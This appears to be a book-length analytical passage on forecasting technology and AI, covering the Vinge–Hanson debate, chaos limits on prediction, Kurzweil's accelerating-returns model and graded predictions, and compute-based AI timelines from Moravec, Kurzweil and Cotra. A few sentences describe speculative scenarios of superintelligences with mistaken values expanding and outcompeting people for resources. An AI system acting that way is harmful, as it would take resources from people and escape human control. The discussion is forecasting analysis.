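Someone forecasting a chess game knows both players' goals, the rules, and the legal moves, but someone forecasting the world after the Singularity may know none of these. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open debate on a mailing list followed. Vinge noted that commenters most often criticized his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

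The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that people might know what the first superintelligences would value, because people would create them or become them and so could influence their values. A superintelligence with advanced technology would then reshape the world to suit those values. Bostrom imagined that the future could follow a small number of paths, each leading to a world that contained as much as possible of one particular value. A forecaster who knew what the most influential people wanted when the first superintelligence appeared could guess the path.

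Bostrom also complained that complete unpredictability would make it pointless to try to influence the outcome, since nobody could anticipate the effects of their actions. That would be inconvenient, but it doesn't make the claim false. His positive argument is stronger, though he acknowledged two limits. The creators might give the machine the wrong values by mistake, and even a forecaster who knew its values might not be able to work out the result. For example, it is not obvious what the universe would look like if a mind wanted it to contain as much pleasure as possible.

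The first limit looks more serious now than it did in 1998. Deep Blue's programmers wrote down the criterion it used to choose moves, but engineers can't read a trained neural network's aims from its code in the same way.

Yudkowsky responds to the problem of unknown aims by arguing that people can recognise good design without knowing its purpose. If explorers found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. They might also infer that the builders were more intelligent than people. Many different aims require energy and materials, so a forecaster could expect a superhuman machine to acquire both, but could predict very little about what it would eventually do with them.

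The rules of the real world are partly known too. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the thirteen, argued that the laws of physics and the theory of computation limit what any mind can do. For example, faster-than-light communication is very probably impossible, and there are problems that no computer can solve efficiently. Such limits rule out some futures, but they aren't enough to predict which of the others will happen.

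The legal moves are the hardest part of the chess analogy to apply to forecasting technology. A chess player can list every move the opponent might make and put a probability on each, but nobody in 1800 could have put a probability on nuclear weapons, because nobody had thought of them.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, has extended the argument about Deep Blue to superintelligence in general. He argues that if a person could accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, the person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the assumption that it is more intelligent. He concludes that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. Like the chess argument, the proof rules out only a complete and exact forecast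 of the actions. A forecaster could still predict some of them, or their overall result.

The result is also harder to forecast if there are several superhuman minds with different aims. Knowing that each is far better than a human would not help anyone predict which one will achieve its aims, just as the Elo formula gives two equally rated players an expected score of 0.5 each, however strong they are. Bostrom suggested that economic reasoning might predict some aspects of such minds' behaviour, as it does for competing firms.

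### Goldfish, insects and noise

Vinge compared people trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem unable to think abstractly. Once a mind has language and can handle abstract ideas, others can explain things to it that it would not have discovered alone. On this view, a mind well above ours might have ideas that we would be slow to find but could still learn. Hanson expected our view of the future to fade gradually into a fog of possibilities. The grandmasters' results fit his view, but they cover only chess.

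As the argument continued on the mailing list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney pointed out that insects predict people quite well in the ways that matter to them. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, some of whom would have caught it. Lice and cockroaches have lived successfully alongside people without any idea of human society. Finney thought that people might likewise predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour while missing most of it. Vinge's flatworm can't appreciate an opera, but it might still benefit from avoiding the audience. The butterfly example is only partly reassuring, because natural selection fitted butterflies to a world that already contained large animals, and people have had no such preparation for superhumans.

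Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He was confident only of a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress in the past. He had also come to think that a more modest kind of superhuman was plausible. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a human mind, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because the rest of it would be correlating vast amounts of information. He described this as an extension of our own situation, since people are conscious of only a small part of what goes on in their minds.

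In a post titled *Singularity*, Hanson told the list that he found the milder wording hard to object to. A few days later he complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint is fair, because the milder claim, though probably true, implies only that forecasts about what comes after the Singularity will be worse than earlier ones, and no longer that forecasters should stop there.

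Hanson and Finney also disagreed about how fast progress would be. Hanson observed that computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated, because the design work had become harder too. If this continued, each improvement in intelligence would help find the next one but also make it harder to find. Finney answered that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to make a difference. Hanson replied that even if computers came to dominate that total and kept improving at the old rate, growth might double only every two years or so, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

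*Can Intelligence Explode?*, by Marcus Hutter, considers how an intelligence explosion in a society of software minds, running on faster and faster computers, would look to people who took no part in it. For a while, these outsiders could record what the minds did and study it in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Later their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could monitor only coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties, such as heat. Hutter also uses information theory to argue that minds that wanted to save memory would compress their data, and since perfectly compressed data are indistinguishable from random noise, the whole society might look like noise from outside.

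This argument applies better to what happens inside the computers than to what they do to everything else. If the machines kept converting more matter into computers, Hutter expects that people would compete with them for resources and lose. The expansion would eventually be too fast to escape, limited only by the speed of light. Bostrom, who was much more optimistic about prediction, had also expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Neither man could test this forecast, but it is fairly definite, given that the world it describes was supposed to be opaque.

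### Chaos limits superhuman forecasters too

Some events are unpredictable for reasons that have nothing to do with how intelligent the forecaster is. A system is chaotic when a tiny difference in its starting point grows exponentially until it changes the outcome completely. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* gives the example of an object whose position x changes every second according to

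x(t) = x(t − 1)² − 1.9.

If someone measures the starting position to within one ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom, their forecast fails after 49 seconds. With a measurement a million times more accurate, it lasts only 74 seconds. At the Planck length, below which no measurement is possible, the forecast would last just over three times as long as the first.

Write δ for the initial error, Δ for the largest error that the forecaster can accept, and τ for the time in which the error doubles. The forecast then lasts for roughly

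T = τ · log2(Δ/δ).

This has the same form as the formula for the date at which a growing quantity reaches a threshold. The logarithm made that date easier to forecast, but here it makes forecasting harder. A million-fold gain in accuracy adds about 20 doublings, which in this example take only about 25 seconds in total.

Meteorologists face the same limit. The paper cites research concluding that local weather forecasts can't reach beyond 15 or 16 days, however good the data become, so a superintelligence could not do better. The paper concludes from this and the Stockfish experiment that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning.

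That conclusion goes too far. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from a group that researches the future of AI, compares tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and no mind could plan a pinball shot through more than a few bounces. Chess lies in between, and it can be played far better than people play it. Some tasks are like pinball, but that doesn't show that most are. The 2020 paper also concedes that a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds ahead of its rivals could dominate trading, so a small advantage can be enough to win.

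Chaos has mixed effects on forecasts of the aftermath. It rules out some of the more extravagant stories about superintelligence, such as one AI Impacts describes, in which a machine changes a person's tone of voice and so sets off a long chain of events that ends in disaster, because no mind could calculate such a chain in advance. Statistical forecasts often still work. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day next July, but averages from past years give the odds.

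Chaos also weakens the reasoning behind predicting Deep Blue's victory. People could forecast the result because Deep Blue could steer the game towards it. A machine that can't foresee the effects of its actions can't steer in the same way, so knowing its goal tells a forecaster less about what will happen. But it can still make corrections. The best pinball players, human or not, react quickly and keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds if they make daily adjustments. A forecaster who knows a superhuman machine's goal should therefore be more confident of results it can reach by repeated correction than of results that depend on one perfectly judged act.

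## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and how his predictions fared

Vinge trusted the hardware curve only up to the Singularity. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of reading machines for the blind and speech recognition software, extends a similar curve through the Singularity to the end of the twenty-first century. He began collecting data on technological progress in about 1980 because he had noticed that most inventions fail because of bad timing, and he wanted to finish his own products when the world was ready for them. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) sets out the theory that grew from this work.

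### Each technology helps to build the next

People use the tools of one stage of technology to build the next, as when engineers design new chips on computers that contain the old ones. A technology that works well also attracts money, which speeds its development. When engineers exhaust one approach, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, they switch to another. He cites this switching to answer the objection that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-curve. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, so by his count Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm.

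Kurzweil puts the first two ideas into a small model. Write W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V for the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge in proportion to the speed of their computers:

V = c1 · W and dW/dt = c2 · V.

Together these give dW/dt = c1 · c2 · W, which is ordinary exponential growth. Now let spending on computers also grow exponentially, as N0 · e^(nt). Then

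dW/dt = c1 · c2 · N0 · e^(nt) · W.

Everything in front of the last W is the growth rate, and it now grows exponentially too, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, which is faster than exponential growth but never reaches infinity.

The model leaves out Hanson's point that design work gets harder as computers improve. Including it in the equations would make c2 fall as W rises. If c2 fell in proportion to 1/W, knowledge would grow only linearly at constant spending, and computers would improve exponentially only while spending on them also grew exponentially.

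Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of how much computing speed $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, using 49 famous calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so exponential growth would appear as a straight line, but his points curve upwards. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He infers that the growth rate is growing exponentially and will continue to.

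Three doubling times are weak evidence for a century-long forecast. They would look much the same if each paradigm had its own constant growth rate and the later ones happened to be faster. In that case, a forecaster could learn very little from the chart about how fast the next paradigm will grow.

### Following progress and forecasting it

Kurzweil uses the word "Singularity" mainly to mean change so fast and deep that it amounts to a break in human history, and he expects progress to "rupture our ability to follow it". Yet in the same essay he uses his curve to predict dates and argues that people can think abstractly well enough to make "meaningful statements" about life after the Singularity. When he wrote his first book in the 1980s, he found it difficult to look past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, but he changed his mind after thinking about it for 20 years.

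People on both sides of the argument about forecasting can therefore quote Kurzweil, but his two claims are compatible. In his account, the people who lose track of progress are those who have not merged with their machines. Following change as it happens is also a different task from forecasting its outline, so someone may be unable to keep up with individual developments and still know when the process will reach a given point.

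Kurzweil's predictions about what follows the Singularity are unevenly supported. He expects nonbiological intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by 2100. This follows from his curve of computing growth, at least if intelligence grows with computing power. He also expects superhuman minds to look like "transcendent servants" to people who remain biological, spending a trivial part of their power on human wishes. This is a forecast of what those minds will want, which can't be inferred from computing speed. Kurzweil's reason is that they will derive from human minds and continue human civilization, which is a much weaker argument than the century of data behind the curve.

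Nor does the curve produce the rupture by itself. Kurzweil fits his data with a formula in which the speed that $1,000 buys in year y is

10^(6 · 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

calculations per second. The doubling time in this formula shrinks by a factor of 3.4 per century. It is about 4 years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and still 8 months in 2045, the year he later named for the Singularity. A product that doubles in power every eight months is hard to keep up with, but people already cope with something close to that. For the rupture, Kurzweil imagines scientists who think a million times faster than people do and make a century of progress in an hour. This is Good's loop, added to the curve.

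### Fewer years of foresight

Kurzweil's doubling times can also support an argument that foresight shrinks as progress accelerates. Suppose people can imagine what they would do with computers a thousand times more powerful than today's, about ten doublings ahead, but nothing beyond that. If people can see n doublings ahead and each takes d years, their foresight in years is

F = n · d.

When n is fixed, F falls in proportion to d. The last column of this table shows how far a forecast date slips if the forecaster sets the threshold ten times too low.

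| Period | Doubling time | Foresight, if people see ten doublings ahead | Delay from a threshold ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | 3 years | 30 years | 10 years |
| 1950–1966 | 2 years | 20 years | 7 years |
| About 2001 | 1 year | 10 years | 3 years |
| 2045, on Kurzweil's formula | 8 months | 7 years | 2 years |

Faster doubling makes it harder to describe the world 20 years from now, but easier to predict when a known threshold will be reached. Someone in 1930 could plan a career around the technology they could foresee, while someone in 2045 might not be able to plan a university degree. Yet by Kurzweil's own reckoning, if he is wrong about a cost by a factor of 100, he will miss the date by only about six years.

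The argument depends on n staying fixed, but n could rise or fall. Better forecasting tools would raise it. It would fall if each doubling brought in more interacting technologies, as Kurzweil expects. F also never reaches zero in his formula, so the argument describes a horizon that moves closer but gives no date at which foresight ends.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil says most long-range forecasts fail because people assume progress will continue at its current rate, which he calls the "intuitive linear" view. On one panel, a Nobel Prize winner said that self-replicating, molecule-sized machines would not appear for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years of progress at the current rate. But he said that because the rate of progress doubles every decade, people would make that much progress in 25 calendar years, and about 20,000 years' worth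 in the twenty-first century.

If the rate of progress is 1 today and doubles every ten years, it will be 2^(t/10) after t years. The progress made in T years is the area under this curve:

P(T) = (10 / ln 2) · (2^(T/10) − 1).

For T = 100, this gives about 14,800 years of progress, and P reaches 100 after about 30 years. Kurzweil's figures follow if each decade runs throughout at the rate it should reach only at its end. The first decade then produces 20 years of progress, the second produces 40, and the first five years of the third produce another 40, for a total of 100 in 25 years. The whole century produces 20,460 years of progress.

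His mistake is small compared with the uncertainty in the doubling time. If the rate of progress doubles every 12 years, the century contains only about 5,600 years of progress, while the first hundred years' worth takes 33 years instead of 30. Also, nobody can measure a "year of progress" across all of technology. Kurzweil counts the time between major innovations, so the result depends on which innovations he considers major.

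Engineers had not built the self-replicating machines by January 2026, when his 25 years ended. With the corrected figure of 30 years, the deadline is about 2031.

### Experiments on how people extend a curve

Psychologists have tested whether intuition is linear. In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a yearly index that grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) each year from 1970, and asked them to estimate its value in 1979. Continuing the curve gives e^10, or about 22,000. Ninety per cent of the participants gave less than half that.

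They did not simply draw a straight line. A follow-up from 1978, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describes the model that fitted the earlier answers. The participants multiplied by a constant factor, as they should have, but the factor was far too small. If the true series grows by e^b at each step, people continue it with a factor of

α · e^(βb),

where α is 1 or a little more and β is typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, someone who sees a quantity double every year continues it as if it grew by 15% a year. As the title suggests, more data points did not help.

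This result partly supports the shrinking-foresight argument, because it implies that the horizon of unaided intuition is a roughly fixed number of doublings. With these values, a person's estimate is too low by a factor of 2^(0.8n) after n doublings, whatever the doubling time. The estimate is ten times too low after about four doublings, which is about 12 years if each doubling takes three years and about 4 years if each takes one.

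*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) treats the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists cited more and more during the COVID-19 pandemic. One possible weakness is that the "correct" answer assumes the growth will continue. Few real quantities nearly triple every year for a decade, so a participant who guessed low may have doubted that the trend would last rather than misjudged it.

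People can also underestimate exponential growth that has already happened, which doubt about the future can't explain. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes a March 2020 study in which participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7% on average.

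*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) found that people made much smaller errors in judging exponential growth when the series fell instead of rising. Kurzweil's chart would show a falling series if it plotted the cost of a calculation instead of the number of calculations that $1,000 buys.

Kurzweil's own remedy is to use a logarithmic axis, and he illustrates it by plotting the number of computers connected to the Internet in two ways. On an ordinary chart, the line looks flat until the mid-1990s and then shoots up, while on a logarithmic chart it rises steadily from the start. Few people noticed when the Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, but everybody noticed when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later.

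A logarithmic axis should help people forecast exponential growth because it turns the curve into a straight line. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found that its 521 participants extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) tested the logarithmic axis directly. The researchers showed 122 volunteers charts of the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. Cases grew by an average of 31% to 38% a day, with the growth rate falling over time. Half of the charts had a logarithmic axis, which the researchers had explained beforehand.

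For the slowest epidemic, the volunteers' estimates were close to the true value with the logarithmic axis and much too low with the ordinary one. For the three fastest epidemics, the logarithmic axis mostly lost its advantage, except over ordinary charts whose axis ran up to 10,000 cases, which made the early growth look flat.

Logarithmic charts also cause errors. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, a 2023 experiment, people who used them made better predictions but often misread the values because they assumed the small marks between the labelled ones were evenly spaced. They slightly overestimated future growth, while people who used ordinary charts slightly underestimated it.

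So people are bad at judging exponential growth by intuition, but they can correct most of the error with a ruler and a logarithmic axis. This supports Kurzweil against anyone who says that exponential growth makes forecasting impossible. But the volunteers only had to continue a curve for ten days, and the researchers had decided in advance how it would continue. A forecaster also has to judge whether a real trend will last, and a ruler and a logarithmic axis don't help with that.

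### Grading the forecasts for 2009 and 2019

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Early in 2010 he said that 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were entirely correct and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. That October, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) counted 147 predictions in the same material and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two categories together make up 86% of the total. Dan Luu's essay *futurist predictions* notes that others often repeat this figure, including Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil.

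Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, looked for graders with less at stake. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that he divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, though only one rated them all. A second group worked separately through Youtopia, a site that rewarded volunteers with points. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 assessors, who each rated 91 statements on average. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

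| Grader | Year forecast | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil and the volunteers scored his predictions differently partly because they treated late ones differently. He had made his forecasts by decade, so he thought it fair to count something that was still a few years away. Much of the rest of the gap comes from how they interpreted his wording. He had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore music players on their sleeves. He had also forecast displays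 that project images directly onto the eye, and he pointed out that such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common.

Kurzweil also defended his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be common. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* that such chips were still a niche product. A 2008 market survey had expected them to reach about a quarter of the memory market by 2015, and only 6% of the rest of the chip market. Rennie's broader complaint was that Kurzweil rejects literal readings of his forecasts when they make him look wrong, but relies on the exact wording when it makes him look right. The examples support this complaint, since Kurzweil asks for a loose reading of "embedded in clothing" and a strict one of his prediction about eye displays.

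The volunteers were not perfect judges either. Commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* suspected that some did not know which products were already on sale, while Kurzweil may have overestimated how widely people used them. Scoring parts of a forecast separately also causes problems. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first statement false and the second true, which gave the forecast half marks even though the important part was wrong.

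Nobody knows what score an ordinary forecaster would have got. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, since many of the statements are quite specific, but he admitted that he could not calculate the chance rate. Some statements were easy, such as the assessors' favourite among the forecasts for 2019, which was that the "human underclass" would still be an issue. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) judged Kurzweil's forecasts surprisingly good and his assessment of himself very inaccurate. Its praise for the forecasts seems right for 2009 but is generous for 2019, when about half of the ratings were plainly "false".

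Kurzweil argues that people underestimate what technology will do in the long run. His own forecasts were less accurate the further ahead he looked, and many failed because what he predicted had not happened yet. He may have been ten years too early, in which case most of his forecasts for 2019 should come true by 2029. Or technology may be moving at half the speed he expected, in which case they should come true by about 2039.

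### Computing power and what people did with it

Kurzweil regards his charts as his most important predictions. In his 2010 review he extended them to 2008 and found that computing power per dollar had stayed on course through the recession, as it had through two world wars and the Great Depression. He said he could not predict which company, project or technical standard would win.

He also predicted accurately when a result depended almost directly on computing speed. In the 1980s he forecast that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

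Kurzweil did much worse at predicting how people would use the technology. For 2009, he expected pupils to work mainly by voice and stylus on computers that weighed less than a pound, while software did the teaching and teachers looked after motivation and well-being. For 2019, he expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room, and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. Every assessor who rated these two forecasts for 2019 called them false.

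Faster computers can make a technology possible, but people must also want it and be able to afford it. In 1999 Kurzweil forecast that by 2019 most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would take place at a distance. The technology was ready years before 2019, but few people used it that way. The pandemic made both forecasts true for a time in 2020.

Kurzweil's record on hardware is also mixed when his forecasts name specific components. He expected computers in 2019 to be built from carbon nanotubes, but manufacturers still used silicon. A commenter on Armstrong's results observed in 2020 that Kurzweil had done better on software. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had become good only in the previous few years, and a forecaster in 1999 who extrapolated from the methods then in use would probably not have expected them. Neural networks, which Kurzweil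 had also forecast, were in wide use by then. He deserves credit for this beyond his hardware charts, because he also had to guess which kind of program would benefit from the extra speed.

Kurzweil narrowed the law over the years. In 2001 he applied it to "all of technology", which was already untrue of aircraft, since the speed record for a crewed jet dates from 1976. By 2010 he had limited it to information technologies, such as computing and genome sequencing, and gave razors as an example of something it does not cover. The narrower law fits the evidence better but is harder to refute, because if a technology stops improving exponentially, Kurzweil can reply that it was never an information technology.

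In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept his main predictions of human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. Good pushed his dates back as they approached, but Kurzweil was already defending 2029 when Rennie wrote about him in 2010, and he has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. As of October 2026, the bet has a little over three years to run. Kurzweil's case for dates like these starts with an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. In 2001, he expected that $1,000 would buy that much computing by about 2023.

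## Estimating when AI arrives from the computing power of the brain

Kurzweil arrived at his date of 2023 by estimating how much computation a human mind needs, extending the trend in how much computation a dollar buys, and finding the year in which the trend reaches the estimate. In the threshold formula, the estimate is X and the trend gives d. A forecaster using this method also has to choose a budget, because a government can afford a brain's worth of computing long before a household can.

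At the 1992 workshop that Vinge described, most participants expected hardware as powerful as a brain in ten to forty years. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about a hundred-fold in ten years and a hundred-million-fold in forty. A million-fold uncertainty about the brain's computing power therefore spreads the predicted dates over only 30 years.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

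The majority's range came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the early 1970s he was writing programs to judge depth from pairs of images, but the computer was much too slow to run them in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, held that existing computers were fast enough and that only ideas were missing, a shortage he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec set out to calculate the speed a thinking machine would need, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

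His later estimates start from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and engineers have written programs that do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the calculation. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

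10^6 · 10 · 100 = 10^9

instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 10^5 and got 10^14.

The estimate of 10^14 instructions a second assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. It also assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together. Moravec pointed out that this total allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which is probably too few to simulate it.

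| When Moravec made the estimate | Operations per second for a brain | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of Apollo, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundred-fold, but his predicted dates moved mainly because he changed his mind about who would pay for the computer. The price of a transistor had been falling 100-fold each decade, or halving every 18 months. Moving from the Apollo project, at a few billion dollars, to the home computer, at $1,000, requires the price to fall more than a million-fold. That takes over 20 halvings, which adds more than 30 years.

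In 1998 Moravec thought the best supercomputers were close to matching the brain's computing power, but he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to produce one artificial human when real ones were plentiful. But he also noted that a program needs training only once, after which every customer's copy comes already trained. He expected manufacturers to train robots on factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots. Companies now train AI in much this way. In 2021 training a single model could already cost millions of dollars, according to Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*. The largest available computer was therefore a better guide than the cheapest to when AI would arrive.

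### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. This is 200 times Moravec's figure, because Kurzweil counted everything the connections can do, while Moravec counted only what a good program would need. Kurzweil expected this much computing power to cost one cent by about 2037, and the power of ten billion brains to cost $1,000 by about 2049.

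In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Ajeya Cotra (2022), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that a dollar bought nearly 10^18 operations in 2020 and that this number doubles about every 2.5 years. If a chip runs for three years, or about 10^8 seconds, $1,000 bought roughly 10^13 operations per second in 2020. On the same trend, it bought about 2 × 10^13 in 2023 and buys about 6 × 10^13 in October 2026.

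Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was too high by a factor of almost 1,000. At Cotra's rate, $1,000 will buy the computing power he estimated for the brain in about 2047. Moravec's estimate was smaller, and that much computing power should become affordable in about 2028, close to the date he gave. The conversion is rough because it depends on how long a chip lasts and how precise each operation has to be, but neither could account for a factor of 1,000. Kurzweil had also already assumed that circuits built for neural networks would give a hundred-fold saving.

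At the slower rate, errors in the brain estimate also shift the date further. A hundred-fold error shifts it by about six years on Kurzweil's curve, but by 17 years when computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing speed needed to run a mind. Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* estimates the total number of operations needed to train one. Engineers train a neural network by giving it a huge number of examples and adjusting its internal connections after each batch. Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive, which Karnofsky defines as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". He has in mind systems that can automate essentially all the work of advancing science. Such systems could arrive before machines surpass people at everything.

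In her main calculations, the computation needed for training depends on the size of the network and the length of the task. She assumed a network about ten times the size of a human brain, to allow for worse design. Practising a task a million times takes far more computation if each attempt lasts an hour than if it lasts a second. But some long tasks can be split into short ones. A network that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay one sentence at a time, without practising on whole essays. The report's technical reviewers disagreed most about this part, because nobody knew how much of scientific research can be split up this way.

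Cotra used six comparisons with biology, or anchors, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32. Cotra's median for this threshold was about 10^28 operations, which allows for machines that learn much less efficiently than children.
- Three neural network anchors use the brain's processing power and assume short, medium or long tasks. The median for short tasks was about 10^31.
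- The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. Its median was about 3 × 10^33.
- The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in the history of life, which comes to more than 10^40 operations.

The thresholds span at least twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that they were all too low. In 2021 Karnofsky wrote that training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting days to months would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets to make such training affordable. According to Karnofsky's summary, she put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The blogger Scott Alexander's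 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, gives the median as 2052.

Two years later Cotra moved her own median to 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The main reason was that she now thought AI would only have to automate AI research, rather than most scientific work, since the resulting systems could soon do the rest. AI research also seemed to need less training on long tasks. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, equivalent to about eight years of progress in hardware.

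Cotra's new forecast gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving in the four years after 2036 and only a 10% chance of arriving in the whole of the 2040s. When a reader questioned this sharp drop, she replied that spending on training was growing unusually fast. If the boom didn't produce transformative AI, she argued, companies would eventually be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing the amount.

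### Hardware without the software

A computer as fast as a brain does nothing intelligent without the right program. According to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Moravec predicted in his 1988 book that human-level AI would arrive in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second. The hardware came ahead of schedule. Moravec described a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers that passed this speed in 2004 and cost about six million dollars, but human-level AI had still not arrived by 2010.

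Moravec replied that researchers can't find the right programs until they have machines fast enough to test them on. For decades, the computers available to AI researchers ran at about a million instructions per second. When the speed rose to 100 million in the 1990s, robots began to do things that had seemed impossible, such as driving long distances at speed. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argues that AI improves at the pace that researchers get faster hardware. The success of neural networks has since supported his view over McCarthy's, but it came too late for the forecast date to be correct.

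Cotra's method deals with the objection more directly. Training is an automated search for the software, so a forecast based on the computing power needed for training already accounts for much of the work of finding it. But the machine also has to practise, and Karnofsky acknowledged that giving it a huge number of attempts at a task such as scientific research may be prohibitively difficult, however much computing power it has.

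### Yudkowsky's critique

Yudkowsky argued that the date of AI's arrival depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters had a graph of the first and almost no information about the other two. X is a constant in the threshold formula, but in Yudkowsky's account it falls as researchers learn more, at a rate nobody knows.

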